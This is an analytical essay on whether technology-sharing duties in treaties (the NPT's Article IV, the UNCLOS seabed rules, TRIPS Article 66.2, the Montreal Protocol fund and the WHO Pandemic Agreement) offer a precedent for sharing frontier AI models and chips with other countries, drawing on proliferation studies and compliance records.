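The treaty began as a plain ban on passing nuclear weapons to states that lacked them, which Washington and Moscow had agreed on by the end of 1966. Many of those states would not give up the option of building them without something in return. The superpowers had to take them seriously, because a US intelligence estimate of 1958 had judged several of them capable of building a bomb within a decade. According to Stafford and Trager, the two governments responded by adding promises about peaceful technology, starting in the second half of 1967. The UN General Assembly approved the final text in June 1968.

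Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever" or to help other states make them. Only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. These were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Under Article II, every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons.

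Article III requires members without nuclear weapons to open all their nuclear material to IAEA inspections, called "safeguards". Members may supply these countries with fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction), or with equipment for producing it, only if safeguards cover the material. The inspections must not hamper a country's economic or technological development.

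Article IV contains the promise to share. It begins by protecting every member's "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. This is a freedom to act, and it doesn't oblige any particular state to supply the technology. All members also "undertake to facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information", and have the right to participate in it. Members in a position to do so "shall also co-operate" in developing peaceful uses further, especially in states without nuclear weapons and with due consideration for poorer regions.

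Suppose the country with the rural nurses asked the United States for a power reactor under Article IV and was refused. To prove a breach, it would have to show that the United States had failed to facilitate the fullest *possible* exchange. The United States could answer that the sale would be unsafe, that no American company wanted to make it, or that it had already trained forty of the country's engineers. The article doesn't mention reactors or set a quantity, price or deadline, and the treaty names no court to settle disputes. A supplier would probably be in breach if it refused all cooperation with every member, but almost certainly not if it refused a particular item to a particular country.

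Stafford and Trager nevertheless call Article IV a positive obligation to share, and its use of the word "shall" supports this reading. They also cite Dane Swango, who disagrees, arguing that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons and was willing to help some that stayed outside the treaty. The two views can be reconciled. The non-nuclear states needed a promise of technology before they would sign, but the wording of the promise they got let suppliers choose what to deliver.

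Article V is far more precise. In the 1960s engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. The treaty bars states without nuclear weapons from owning the explosives, so it requires its members to ensure that those states get the benefits of any such explosions. They were to receive these benefits without discrimination, through an international body on which they were adequately represented. The charge for the explosives was to be as low as possible and exclude research and development costs.

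This closely resembles hosted access to AI, because the supplier provides the service and keeps the device. The pricing rule would also be easy to adapt. A health ministry would pay for the computing power each answer uses but not for training the model. Article V was the most exact promise in the NPT, but no state ever received an explosion under it, and hardly anyone still wanted the technology. The United States ended its own programme in the 1970s, and the treaty's members have since agreed to read the article in the light of the 1996 test-ban treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions.

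### How suppliers narrowed the exchange after 1974

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, with heavy water from the United States, on the understanding that India would use both peacefully. India called the test a peaceful explosion. It had never joined the NPT, so the test did not break the treaty, but it showed that a recipient could make a nuclear explosive with an ordinary research reactor and its own plutonium extraction plant.

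The main supplier states began to meet in London and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 they published common guidelines, with a list of goods they would export only under safeguards. They also agreed to show restraint in exporting plants for enrichment, which concentrates the kind of uranium that bombs need, and for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. A US law of the same year required most customers to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities, including those built without American help. The whole group adopted this condition in 1992.

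None of this changed the text of Article IV. The suppliers decided among themselves what "possible" meant, and developing countries have complained ever since that a club of exporters rewrote a promise made to them. The suppliers can reply that Article IV protects peaceful uses only if they conform to Articles I and II, so a state can't demand an item that would help it break the ban. That is a good argument for withholding a reprocessing plant from a country suspected of wanting a bomb, but a weaker one for withholding it from nearly every country.

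Washington has sometimes gone further and asked buyers to give up a right that the treaty recognises. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates renounced making nuclear fuel, and Taiwan later accepted the same condition. Cleary calls this condition the "Gold Standard" in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*. The Emirates may have made an excellent deal, since they got four large reactors, but they had to bargain for them.

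Once suppliers set conditions, the exchange also gave states a reason to join the NPT. Stafford and Trager cite Rebecca Gibbons's finding that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join, because after 1974 most major suppliers would help only those that had joined non-proliferation agreements. But suppliers could waive their conditions. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India, which was still outside the treaty, so that it could buy foreign reactors and fuel.

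### Did peaceful help spread the bomb?

*Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a robust debate over whether the regime around the IAEA has done more harm than good. Miller sets out three ways a civilian programme might lead to a bomb. It could provide the means, since it trains engineers and every power reactor produces plutonium. It could create a motive, if having the technology tempts the government to seek weapons or the nuclear establishment lobbies for them. And it could provide cover, because a state can claim that an enrichment plant is for reactor fuel.

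Scholars who have tested the connection statistically include Miller, Fuhrmann in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Kroenig in *Importing the Bomb* (2009), and Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), whose result Miller reports. They reach different answers partly because they count different things as help.

| Study | What counts as nuclear help | Result |
|---|---|---|
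| Fuhrmann | Civilian cooperation agreements, covering even training and research reactors | Recipients were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they faced threats |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA technical aid on the nuclear fuel cycle | Recipients were more likely to seek weapons |
| Kroenig | Bomb designs, weapons-grade material, or help with enrichment or reprocessing plants | Recipients were about eight times as likely to acquire weapons |
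| Miller | Running or building power reactors (a programme, not help as such) | No significant increase in seeking or acquiring weapons |

Kroenig's data cover 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. Nine states acquired nuclear weapons in that time, and three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received what he calls sensitive assistance. He estimated that such help raised a country's yearly risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by 711%, holding constant its income, industry, rivalries, alliances, form of government and trade. He estimated that having enough heavy industry raised the risk by nearly 3,000%.

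An eightfold rise still leaves the annual risk small. Nine acquisitions in 5,901 country-years is about 0.15% a year, and eight times that is a little over 1%. The estimate is also very uncertain. Kroenig's standard error implies a range from roughly twice to 28 times the risk, as one would expect from a model with as many explanatory variables as new nuclear states. Still, the raw figures also show a higher rate among recipients. Three of the twelve countries he lists as recipients had the bomb by 2000, compared with six of the 144 or so others, and a fourth recipient, North Korea, tested one in 2006.

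The governments that got sensitive help may simply have been those that wanted a bomb most. Kroenig tried to account for this by looking only at the 18 countries with weapons programmes, where help still raised the risk by 338%. When he compared recipients with similar countries that had received nothing, the increase was over 1,200%. Neither test can fully measure how determined a government was.

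In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and one small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design and trained its scientists, and by 1967 Israel had a bomb. China supplied Pakistan with enrichment technology in the early 1980s, and Chinese technicians stayed until the plant worked. Iraq, with little such help, tried one enrichment method after another during the 1980s and failed. Recipients also became suppliers. The Soviet Union helped China, which helped Pakistan, which passed technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

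None of the transfers behind those three arsenals was made to fulfil Article IV. The Soviet Union helped China, and France helped Israel, before the treaty existed. France and China helped Pakistan later, but none of those three countries belonged to the treaty at the time. Kroenig's result is good evidence for Article I, the duty not to spread weapons, but it provides little evidence about the danger of sharing reactors and training, which he deliberately left out.

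Fuhrmann's claim is more troubling for anyone who wants a duty to share, because it concerns the help that Article IV promises. He found that training nuclear scientists or providing a research reactor made weapons more likely, and the published abstract adds that "proliferation-proof" nuclear assistance does not exist. India illustrates his point better than Kroenig's, because its bomb depended on a foreign research reactor, yet it does not appear on Kroenig's list. Brown and Kaplow's finding is troubling for a different reason: the aid they studied came from the IAEA, which is supposed to keep such aid peaceful.

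Kroenig and three others responded to Fuhrmann's article in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). Fuhrmann's own work on suppliers gives one reason for caution. If suppliers give civilian help for strategic reasons, they will often give it to friends with dangerous neighbours, which have the strongest reasons to want a bomb. Some of the apparent effect of help may therefore be due to the threat from those neighbours. Stafford and Trager also point out that, in Fuhrmann's data, joining the NPT made a state less likely to start a weapons programme. This suggests that help may be safer under a treaty than without one.

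Miller agrees that a nuclear energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but he argues that it also makes one politically harder. Foreign intelligence agencies watch such programmes closely and can observe the reactors, infiltrate the trade with foreign firms, and learn from the inspections. A government that depends on nuclear power also has more to lose from sanctions. These restraints exist largely because governments feared from the start that reactors would spread weapons, and acted on that fear. The lack of a statistically significant effect in Miller's study doesn't prove that energy programmes are harmless, since so few countries have ever built a bomb that a real effect could easily go undetected.

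His explanation creates a problem for the argument from dependence. If Miller is right, civilian nuclear programmes led to few bombs partly because the countries running them needed to keep foreign cooperation. A recipient with its own AI model weights, chips and engineers would be less dependent on other countries, and therefore harder to restrain.

### Egypt and Ukraine

Stafford and Trager name Egypt and Ukraine as countries that civilian assistance helped persuade not to develop or keep nuclear weapons, though neither case is clear-cut.

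Egypt signed the NPT in 1968 but ratified it only in 1981, after it had made peace with Israel and while it hoped to buy power reactors. Kroenig, however, attributes Egypt's lack of a bomb to the refusal of the Soviet Union, and then China, to give it the sensitive nuclear help it sought from the 1960s. His table also lists French help with reprocessing from 1980, which fits this explanation poorly. Construction of Egypt's first power reactor did not begin until 2022, so if the hope of reactors kept Egypt from building a bomb, it did so for four decades while Egypt received very little in return.

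Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, though Moscow kept operational control of them. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia in return for fuel for its power reactors, American money, and assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States that they would respect its borders. The fuel was civilian nuclear help that Ukraine needed, but it was payment under a separate deal for the uranium in the warheads, and Ukraine could not have claimed it under Article IV. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine had already burned the fuel by then, but the assurance about its borders still depended on Russia's willingness to keep it.

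The wider record is more encouraging. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine have them, although Stafford and Trager cite an estimate that about 40 could build them. They acknowledge that American protection of its allies explains part of this gap. Germany and Japan had the industry to build bombs, but they also had an ally with thousands of them, so nobody can say how much difference access to reactors made.

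### From plutonium to model weights

A successful nuclear treaty supports an AI version only if the features that made it work also exist for AI. Hatz finds that critics of the comparison most often point to differences in the technology itself: AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect, it changes fast, and private companies lead its development. She replies that the comparison is useful even where it fails, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. That seems right, although the 43 works she selected can't settle how good the analogy is. They all draw lessons from the nuclear case, so they are unlikely to include the views of people who think it has nothing to teach.

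Inspectors can check whether nuclear material is missing. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount a state needs for a first bomb, so a plant that takes in 100 kilograms and can account for only 92 may be missing enough for one. A model's weights can be copied without anything going missing. An inspector might find the model on the health ministry's server on Monday and again on Friday, even though somebody copied it on Wednesday. The resale of nuclear technology from China through Pakistan to Libya took decades and required technicians, machines and ships. Anyone with access to a model's weights could send them to a buyer in an afternoon, though the buyer would still need chips to run them.

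Fuel also gives a nuclear supplier continuing leverage. A typical power reactor needs new fuel every year or two, so a supplier that suspects cheating can withhold the next delivery. Model weights can be used indefinitely once delivered, so a supplier of AI would keep more of this leverage by hosting the model or delivering new models on a schedule than by making a single transfer.

Peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology are partly separable. Fuel for most power reactors contains less than 5% uranium-235, whereas weapons designers want about 90%. The plutonium in used fuel cannot be used in a bomb until a reprocessing plant extracts it. A supplier can therefore sell a reactor but refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants. This separation is imperfect, as India showed, but Kroenig's distinction between sensitive and other assistance depends on it, as do the suppliers' guidelines.

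A general AI model has no such gap. The same weights can be used to advise a nurse on drug doses and to look for flaws in a hospital's software, and whoever holds them can train away the model's safeguards. Hickey, whom Hatz cites, concludes from arms control that engineers should make civilian and military AI easier to tell apart. For now, the practical equivalent of a reactor without a reprocessing plant is a narrow system, such as a weather model, or a general one that stays on its provider's servers. Stafford and Trager compare civilian nuclear technology to ordinary AI and the bomb to the decisive discovery. But the negotiators in 1968 knew what they were banning, because the bomb already existed.

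Governments built the first bombs, but by the 1960s companies such as Westinghouse and General Electric were selling reactors abroad under government licence. Article IV of the NPT could accommodate these companies because it never required a government to make them sell. A similar article on AI could accommodate today's private AI firms just as easily, but a duty to deliver model weights would go beyond anything in the NPT.

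Chips are the closest equivalent in AI to fissile material. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues argue that hardware gives governments a means of control that data and algorithms do not, because chips are physical objects and few companies make them. But they also say that chips are harder to detect than fissile material because they give off no radiation, and that a developer can undermine hardware controls by releasing a model's weights, which has no real nuclear parallel. Baker, whom Hatz also cites, thinks that checks on an AI treaty might become about as hard as those nuclear inspectors have managed, if the checks focus on chips and governments prepare the methods in time.

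The comparison with uranium is slightly off, because a reactor uses up its fuel, while a chip works for years and its owner can switch it overnight from nursing advice to another use. In this respect a chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium. Nuclear suppliers have mostly refused to export centrifuges and have sold enriched fuel instead. If the parallel holds, nuclear practice favours selling AI services to other countries over sending them large numbers of chips, which is the opposite of what the argument from dependence supports.

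The politics also differ. Governments had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, but they still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States and China have no comparable understanding about AI.

Under the NPT, the two main rivals also made a joint offer to third countries and were not obliged to restrain each other in exchange for technology. The closest AI equivalent would be an offer by the United States and China to countries such as France, Japan or South Korea, which might otherwise build frontier AI together. The treaty is therefore a poor precedent for the argument about preventing a race, which mainly supports sharing between the leading states. Ding, also in Hatz's review, studied American efforts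 to cooperate with Moscow and Beijing on nuclear safety, some of which failed, and found that sharing complex technology required considerable trust because each side risked revealing secrets.

### A duty to share beside a duty not to spread

The NPT contains both kinds of duty, and its members have treated them very differently. The IAEA pays for its inspections mostly from dues that every member state must pay, but for most of its technical cooperation from a fund of voluntary contributions. A government that gave nothing to the fund might annoy other members, but the IAEA would not report it to the Security Council, as it did Iran over its hidden nuclear work.

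The precedent supports a ban on spreading dangerous technology, checked by inspectors, much better than it supports a duty to hand technology over. Article IV got the treaty signed, gave recipients an argument to use against suppliers, and made a general refusal to cooperate hard to defend. But actual sharing depended on what suppliers wanted and what each customer could offer. A country with few engineers, no plans for a bomb and little strategic value had the same rights under Article IV as Japan but received far less.

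When governments needed a particular delivery, they named it in a separate agreement. In 1994 the United States agreed to arrange two power reactors for North Korea, totaling about 2,000 megawatts, with a target date of 2003. In exchange, North Korea would freeze the reactors that were producing its plutonium. This was much closer to an obligation to share than anything in Article IV, and both governments could see when the other fell behind. The reactors ran years late. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and early the next year North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT and restarted its plutonium reactor. The builders abandoned the site in 2006 with neither reactor finished, and North Korea tested its first bomb that October.

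## Treaties that required technology transfer in other fields

The nuclear treaty's vague promise let suppliers decide what to share, so it can't show whether a more precise duty would have worked. Four agreements in other fields offer better evidence. The Law of the Sea Convention obliged mining companies to sell their technology on demand. The TRIPS agreement on intellectual property obliges rich states to offer their companies incentives to transfer technology. The Montreal Protocol pays poorer countries to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the WHO Pandemic Agreement would trade vaccines for virus samples. Only the Montreal Protocol has clearly succeeded so far.

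### The seabed rule that industrial states refused

In the 1960s engineers hoped to collect manganese nodules, potato-sized lumps that lie several kilometres down on the ocean floor and contain nickel, copper and cobalt. No state owned the floor far from the coasts, and developing countries feared that the few states with the machinery would take all the minerals. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed that the deep seabed should belong to humanity as a whole. The *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1982) made the deep seabed and its minerals "the common heritage of mankind".

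Under this principle, no state or company may claim any part of the deep seabed. The International Seabed Authority manages the minerals for everyone's benefit and must share the proceeds fairly. The Convention also gave the Authority its own mining company, the Enterprise, which had no ships, machines or engineers.

Article 5 of Annex III was meant to solve that problem. It required any company that wanted to mine to describe its equipment to the Authority and promise to make its technology available to the Enterprise "on fair and reasonable commercial terms and conditions" whenever the Authority asked. The Enterprise first had to look for something equally good on the open market. If it found nothing, the company had to license its machinery and know-how, including manuals and training, and commercial arbitrators would settle any dispute over the price. The company could not use another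 firm's equipment that was not on general sale unless that firm made the same promise. Developing countries that wanted to mine sites reserved for them could also demand technology. The promise would have lapsed ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

Companies could therefore charge for the technology they had to transfer. President Ronald Reagan still refused to sign the Convention in 1982, partly because its seabed rules made the transfer of private technology compulsory. Britain and West Germany also stayed out. By late 1993 sixty states had ratified, enough for the Convention to take effect a year later, but nearly all of them were developing countries. Without the industrial states, the Authority would have had little money and hardly any companies to license. Metal prices had also fallen and commercial mining looked a long way off, so developing countries lost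 little of immediate value by making concessions.

The *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (1994) prevails over the Convention's seabed chapter wherever the two conflict. Section 5 provides that Annex III Article 5, the Convention's technology-transfer rule, "shall not apply". Under the principles that replaced it, the Enterprise and developing states must look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they can't get it, the Authority may ask the mining companies and their governments to cooperate, but nobody has to hand over a particular machine. The Authority signed its first exploration contracts years after the 1994 Agreement, so the original rule never applied to any company.

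Germany, Japan and Britain joined within three years, and the Convention now has 172 parties. The United States has still not joined, although UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. will not be obligated to transfer technology under UNCLOS* points out that the change freed American companies from compulsory transfer. It also cites Article 302, which lets a state withhold information whose disclosure would harm its essential security interests. Reagan rejected the Convention even though it already contained this exception. A security exception in an AI treaty might therefore not be enough to persuade a government that objects to compulsion itself.

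Private companies objected to the rule because it would have made them equip the Enterprise, a competitor. An AI developer would probably object for a similar reason if it had to license its model to a publicly owned rival at a price set by arbitrators, even if the price were fair.

### Can a shared heritage include what companies made?

The seabed treaty treated the nodules as the common heritage of humanity, but not the mining machines or anything else a company had made. Annex III also gives the miner title to the minerals once it has brought them up, in return for payments to the Authority. The duty to license machinery came from the contract, as one of the terms a company accepted in exchange for a legally secure site.

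Supporters who regard training data as a shared inheritance could reply that the data is like the seabed and the weights are like the refined metal. But under the seabed model, the developer would own the weights and owe a payment for the data. At 1% of revenue, a company that earned $50 billion a year would pay $500 million, which would be a large sum for an AI fund but wouldn't give any country a copy of the model.

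The comparison also fails because training doesn't use up the data. Mining sites have to be allocated because two companies can't collect the same nodule, but any number of developers can train on the same encyclopaedia. Many authors and newspapers also own parts of the training data and would dispute humanity's claim to it.

UNESCO's member states faced a similar question in the 1990s, when companies were patenting genes. Their 1997 declaration called the human genome the heritage of humanity "in a symbolic sense" and barred financial gain from it only "in its natural state". Companies could still profit from the drugs and tests they developed.

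Governments could still declare frontier models a common heritage by treaty. The duty to share them would then depend on those governments' consent, and the leading states have little more reason to agree than Reagan had to sign the Law of the Sea Convention. The Moon Agreement of 1979 applies the principle to the Moon's resources, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined it. The principle is more promising for publicly funded AI research, which a government can publish without taking anything from a company.

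### A duty to offer incentives

The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) has bound members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) since 1995 and obliges them to protect foreigners' patents, copyrights and trade secrets. Developing countries regarded technology transfer as part of what they would get in return. Article 66.2 covers transfer to the least developed countries, a group of very poor states listed by the UN. Developed members "shall provide incentives to enterprises and institutions in their territories" to encourage technology transfer to those countries, so that they can build "a sound and viable technological base".

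The duty is binding, but a state fulfils it by offering incentives. If a government offers a tax credit to any company that trains engineers in Tanzania and no company applies, the government can still argue that it has complied. The duty might not cover the country with the rural nurses at all, because many middle-income countries are not on the UN's list.

The fullest check on compliance is Moon (2008), *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?*, which covers every report that developed countries sent to the WTO between 1999 and 2007. The reports described 292 programmes. Moon checked whether each one targeted the least developed WTO members and involved some kind of technology transfer, which she defined broadly enough to include support for primary schools. Only 90 programmes targeted those countries, and 64 of these (22% of all 292) involved technology transfer.

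Some of the other entries are hard to see as technology transfer. Australia listed about $300 million for better governance. Spain listed a patent database for Latin America, where Moon found no eligible country. Ireland said it wasn't involved in technology transfer but argued that its aid helped countries benefit from transfers by others. Only Sweden claimed that Article 66.2 had led to a particular programme. Nine of the 30 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, never sent their own reports, though European Union reports arguably covered five of them.

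Moon had only the governments' own descriptions, which are probably exaggerated. She did not measure how much technology reached anyone, so her study can't show that the poorest countries received nothing. It does show that there is little evidence the duty changed what rich countries did. She found the same three years later in *Meaningful Technology Transfer to LDCs* (2011).

Reporting has grown. According to WTO (2023), nine developed members, counting the EU as one, described more than 754 programmes for 2018 to 2020, and every least developed member benefited from some of them. But a longer list doesn't prove that governments gave additional help, especially when they can include programmes they already had.

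The article's wording explains much of this. The agreement does not define "developed country" or "technology transfer", and it sets no required amount of transfer. When Moon wrote, no least developed country had brought a complaint, and she doubted that anyone could predict how the WTO would decide one. The poorest countries haven't had to meet most of their own TRIPS duties either, because WTO members have repeatedly postponed them, now until 2034.

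The beneficiaries' latest request is modest. Thirty years after rich states accepted a mandatory rule, a coalition of African, Caribbean, Pacific and least developed countries has proposed a voluntary list of incentives that rich states might use to comply with it. South Centre's *Analysis of Intellectual Property Issues Ahead of the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) supports the proposal but notes that the WTO's General Council took no decision on it in December 2025.

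A leading state could accept an AI version of Article 66.2 while changing almost nothing it does. The United States, for example, could report the existing loans and guarantees in its AI export programme as incentives. Another item on the proposed list might do more: governments would give extra points in public tenders to bidders that plan to transfer technology to poor countries. Governments buy a lot of AI, so a developer competing for a large contract might well agree to train some engineers in Uganda.

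### The fund that paid for safer chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. They destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Governments agreed to cut CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, but China and India stayed out at first. Both expected their people to buy hundreds of millions of refrigerators, and saw no reason to pay more for substitutes to solve a problem rich countries had mostly caused.

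In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol added provisions on funding and technology transfer. Article 10 created a fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries' compliance. Rich members pay into it according to the UN's scale for its own budget. Article 10A obliges every party to take "every practicable step" to ensure that the best available substitutes reach developing countries quickly, under "fair and most favourable conditions". China and India joined the treaty after these changes.

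The incremental cost is the extra cost of changing to the safer chemical. If a refrigerator factory needs $900,000 for new equipment and training but will save $100,000 by using less material, the fund should pay $800,000. The parties' agreed list of eligible costs includes patents and royalties, so the owner of a substitute gets paid and the factory doesn't have to rely on anyone's generosity. The fund's executive committee has seven developing and seven developed countries, and neither group can outvote the other.

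A developing country has to phase out the chemicals on a timetable, usually about ten years behind rich countries, but under the treaty its ability to do so is understood to depend on the promised help. If the money or technology doesn't arrive, the country can notify the treaty's secretariat, and the other parties can't begin non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the case. The recipient's duty is therefore conditional on the givers' performance, whereas most proposals for conditional AI sharing only make the givers' duty conditional on the recipient's.

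By the mid-2020s the fund had approved roughly $4 billion for projects in more than 140 countries. Its budget for 2024 to 2026 was $965 million, or about $320 million a year. Countries have eliminated around 98% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty covers, compared with 1990 levels. In 2022 an international panel of scientists expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

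The transfer of technology was less smooth than these results suggest. Indian companies that wanted to make HFC-134a, a substitute for CFCs in refrigerators, complained that the foreign owners of the technology asked very high prices or wanted control of the business. An Indian company eventually developed its own process. The treaty did not force owners to sell, and the fund could not make them. Some substitutes, including HFC-134a, also turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so the fund is now paying factories to change again. An AI fund would also have to expect to pay for replacements, because AI technology would become outdated faster than refrigerators do.

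Some producers also cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell once the Chinese government enforced the ban. Instruments in South Korea and Japan could detect the gas in the air, but there is no comparable way to detect a copied AI model.

Rich states paid into the Montreal Protocol's fund because they needed other countries to cut CFCs too. A CFC molecule released in Delhi does as much harm to the ozone layer as one released in Chicago, so emissions from Indian refrigerators could have cancelled out American cuts. The treaty also banned trade in the chemicals with countries that didn't join, and DuPont, the largest producer, supported controls once it expected to sell substitutes. It's hard to tell how much of the treaty's success was due to the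 fund, because all these things happened together.

The fund paid for a replacement for the dangerous technology, not for the technology itself. In AI, the nearest equivalent is a fund for the extra cost of safety. If a treaty obliged members to test medical models before using them and to protect data centres from theft, the fund could pay the health ministry's testers and security engineers. Guterres made a similar request in Barbados, asking for support so that every country can put safety measures into practice. Leading states would have their own reason to contribute if they feared that poorly protected copies of their models abroad could be stolen and misused. They would have much less reason to pay for the assistant itself.

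### Vaccines in exchange for virus samples

During the COVID-19 pandemic, rich countries bought most of the early vaccines, and Pfizer and Moderna declined to share their methods with a WHO-backed project in South Africa. In response, the World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but no state has yet been able to sign it.

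The WHO Pandemic Agreement's article on technology transfer obliges parties to promote and facilitate transfer "as mutually agreed". Negotiators argued over this phrase for months. Several rich states wanted the text to make clear that transfer is voluntary. Many developing countries feared that the word "voluntary" would be used to challenge compulsory licences, which let someone make a patented product without the owner's consent. TRIPS already permits these licences. Negotiators compromised by adding a footnote that defines "as mutually agreed" as willingly undertaken and on mutually agreed terms, but leaves rights under other treaties unchanged.

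A government can still override a patent, but a company that refuses to teach its methods abroad breaks no rule. Overriding patents would be even less useful for AI. A patent at least describes the invention, whereas developers keep their weights and training methods secret, so a licence would not give a university in another country access to them.

The British ambassador, Simon Manley, argued in 2023 that the WTO was the right place to discuss obligations on intellectual property, according to KEI, a group that campaigns for access to medicines. But the South Centre finds that some WTO members are now routinely reluctant to discuss the subject there.

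The other part of the agreement is more ambitious. Vaccine makers need samples or genetic sequences of a new virus, and these often come from poor countries. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories after an Australian company used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesia expected it could not afford. The dispute led in 2011 to a scheme in which manufacturers sign contracts to set aside part of their output in an influenza pandemic. The scheme is untested because there has been no influenza pandemic since.

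Article 12 would do the same for other pathogens. Each participating manufacturer would sign a contract to give WHO rapid access to a targeted 20% of its production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic emergency. It would donate at least half of that and reserve the rest for sale at affordable prices. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), which opposes the agreement, reports these terms accurately.

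Governments left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, but they missed the original deadline of May 2026 and still haven't agreed on it. Countries can't sign and ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November with what the chairs called significant progress. Three more rounds are due between January and March, and the new deadline is May 2027, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026).

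The main dispute is whether everyone who uses the data must accept a contract. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want to allow anonymous access to genetic sequences. That would speed up research, but nobody could hold an anonymous user to a promise to supply vaccines. African countries have proposed keeping the samples and data under national or regional control. A manufacturer would have to accept a data access agreement and sign a contract with WHO before receiving any samples or data. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Algeria, speaking for the African countries, said "access by design and benefit by convenience" would not earn the trust of those who provide the samples.

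Some delegates replied that manufacturers may get the sequences elsewhere. Pakistan answered that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having lawful and traceable access to it. That is true, but a company in a hurry may not care about the difference. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, adds that in September states were still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part, and even how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential.

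A country has a better chance of bargaining with data it hasn't published than with a public newspaper archive, because AI developers have already copied most of the public web. Its health ministry could keep recordings of nurses and doctors on its own servers and admit only developers that sign a contract guaranteeing, for example, ten years of cheap access to any model trained on them. Such a contract would bind the company whether or not its government had joined a treaty. Likewise, an American vaccine maker that needs samples could still sign a contract with WHO, even though the United States left the organization in January 2026.

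But the ministry's bargaining position would be weaker than Indonesia's, because every maker of bird flu vaccine needs the current virus, while an AI developer can ignore a national language if the market is small. Article 12 also provides for finished products. The AI equivalent would be a reserved share of hosted access, perhaps during a wave of cyberattacks, which would leave a country as dependent on its supplier as before.

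### Exact wording, money and something to trade

| Regime | How binding is it? | Who pays? | What conditions apply? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed rule, 1982 | Exact duty on mining companies, with binding arbitration on price | The buyer, at a commercial price | The Enterprise must first fail to find the technology on the open market | Industrial states refused it, and the 1994 Agreement removed it before anyone had used it |
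| TRIPS Article 66.2 | Binding duty to offer incentives, with no amount | Each developed state decides what to spend | The recipient must be a least developed WTO member | Many reports, but little evidence of additional transfer |
| Montreal Protocol, as amended in 1990 | Binding duties, with contributions on the UN scale | Developed states, through a fund | Recipients phase out the chemicals, and can seek relief if help fails | Around 98% of the chemicals eliminated |
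| WHO Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Technology transfer only as mutually agreed; production shares binding through contracts | Manufacturers donate some products and sell others at affordable prices | Countries share samples and data; manufacturers share products | Not yet open for signature in November 2026 |

The seabed rule had the most exact wording and the worst result. An exact duty shows the states that must perform it what they stand to lose. Article 66.2 has the opposite weakness, since it required so little that every developed WTO member could accept it. The drafters of an AI treaty can't avoid this problem through better wording alone.

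The climate convention of 1992 shows how much a promise to transfer technology depends on how it is funded. Moon quotes its commitment that developed states will take "all practicable steps to promote, facilitate and finance, as appropriate," the transfer of environmental technology, which is very close to the Montreal Protocol's "every practicable step". The convention also obliges developed states to meet the "agreed full incremental costs" of developing countries' measures, including technology transfer. But the Global Environment Facility, the first fund to do this, depends on voluntary pledges, whereas the Montreal Protocol sets each rich member's share by the UN scale of assessments. Developing countries have complained for decades that too little climate technology has arrived.

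Four treaties are too few to prove what makes a duty to share technology work, and the ozone problem was unusually manageable because it involved few chemicals and had affordable substitutes. Still, the ozone treaty probably has the best record partly because rich states badly needed something from poor ones. In AI, leading states may need other countries to guard chips against smuggling or to enforce safety rules. Malaysia and Singapore, where the US government worries about chips being diverted, could ask for more in return than a country with few chips and a small market.

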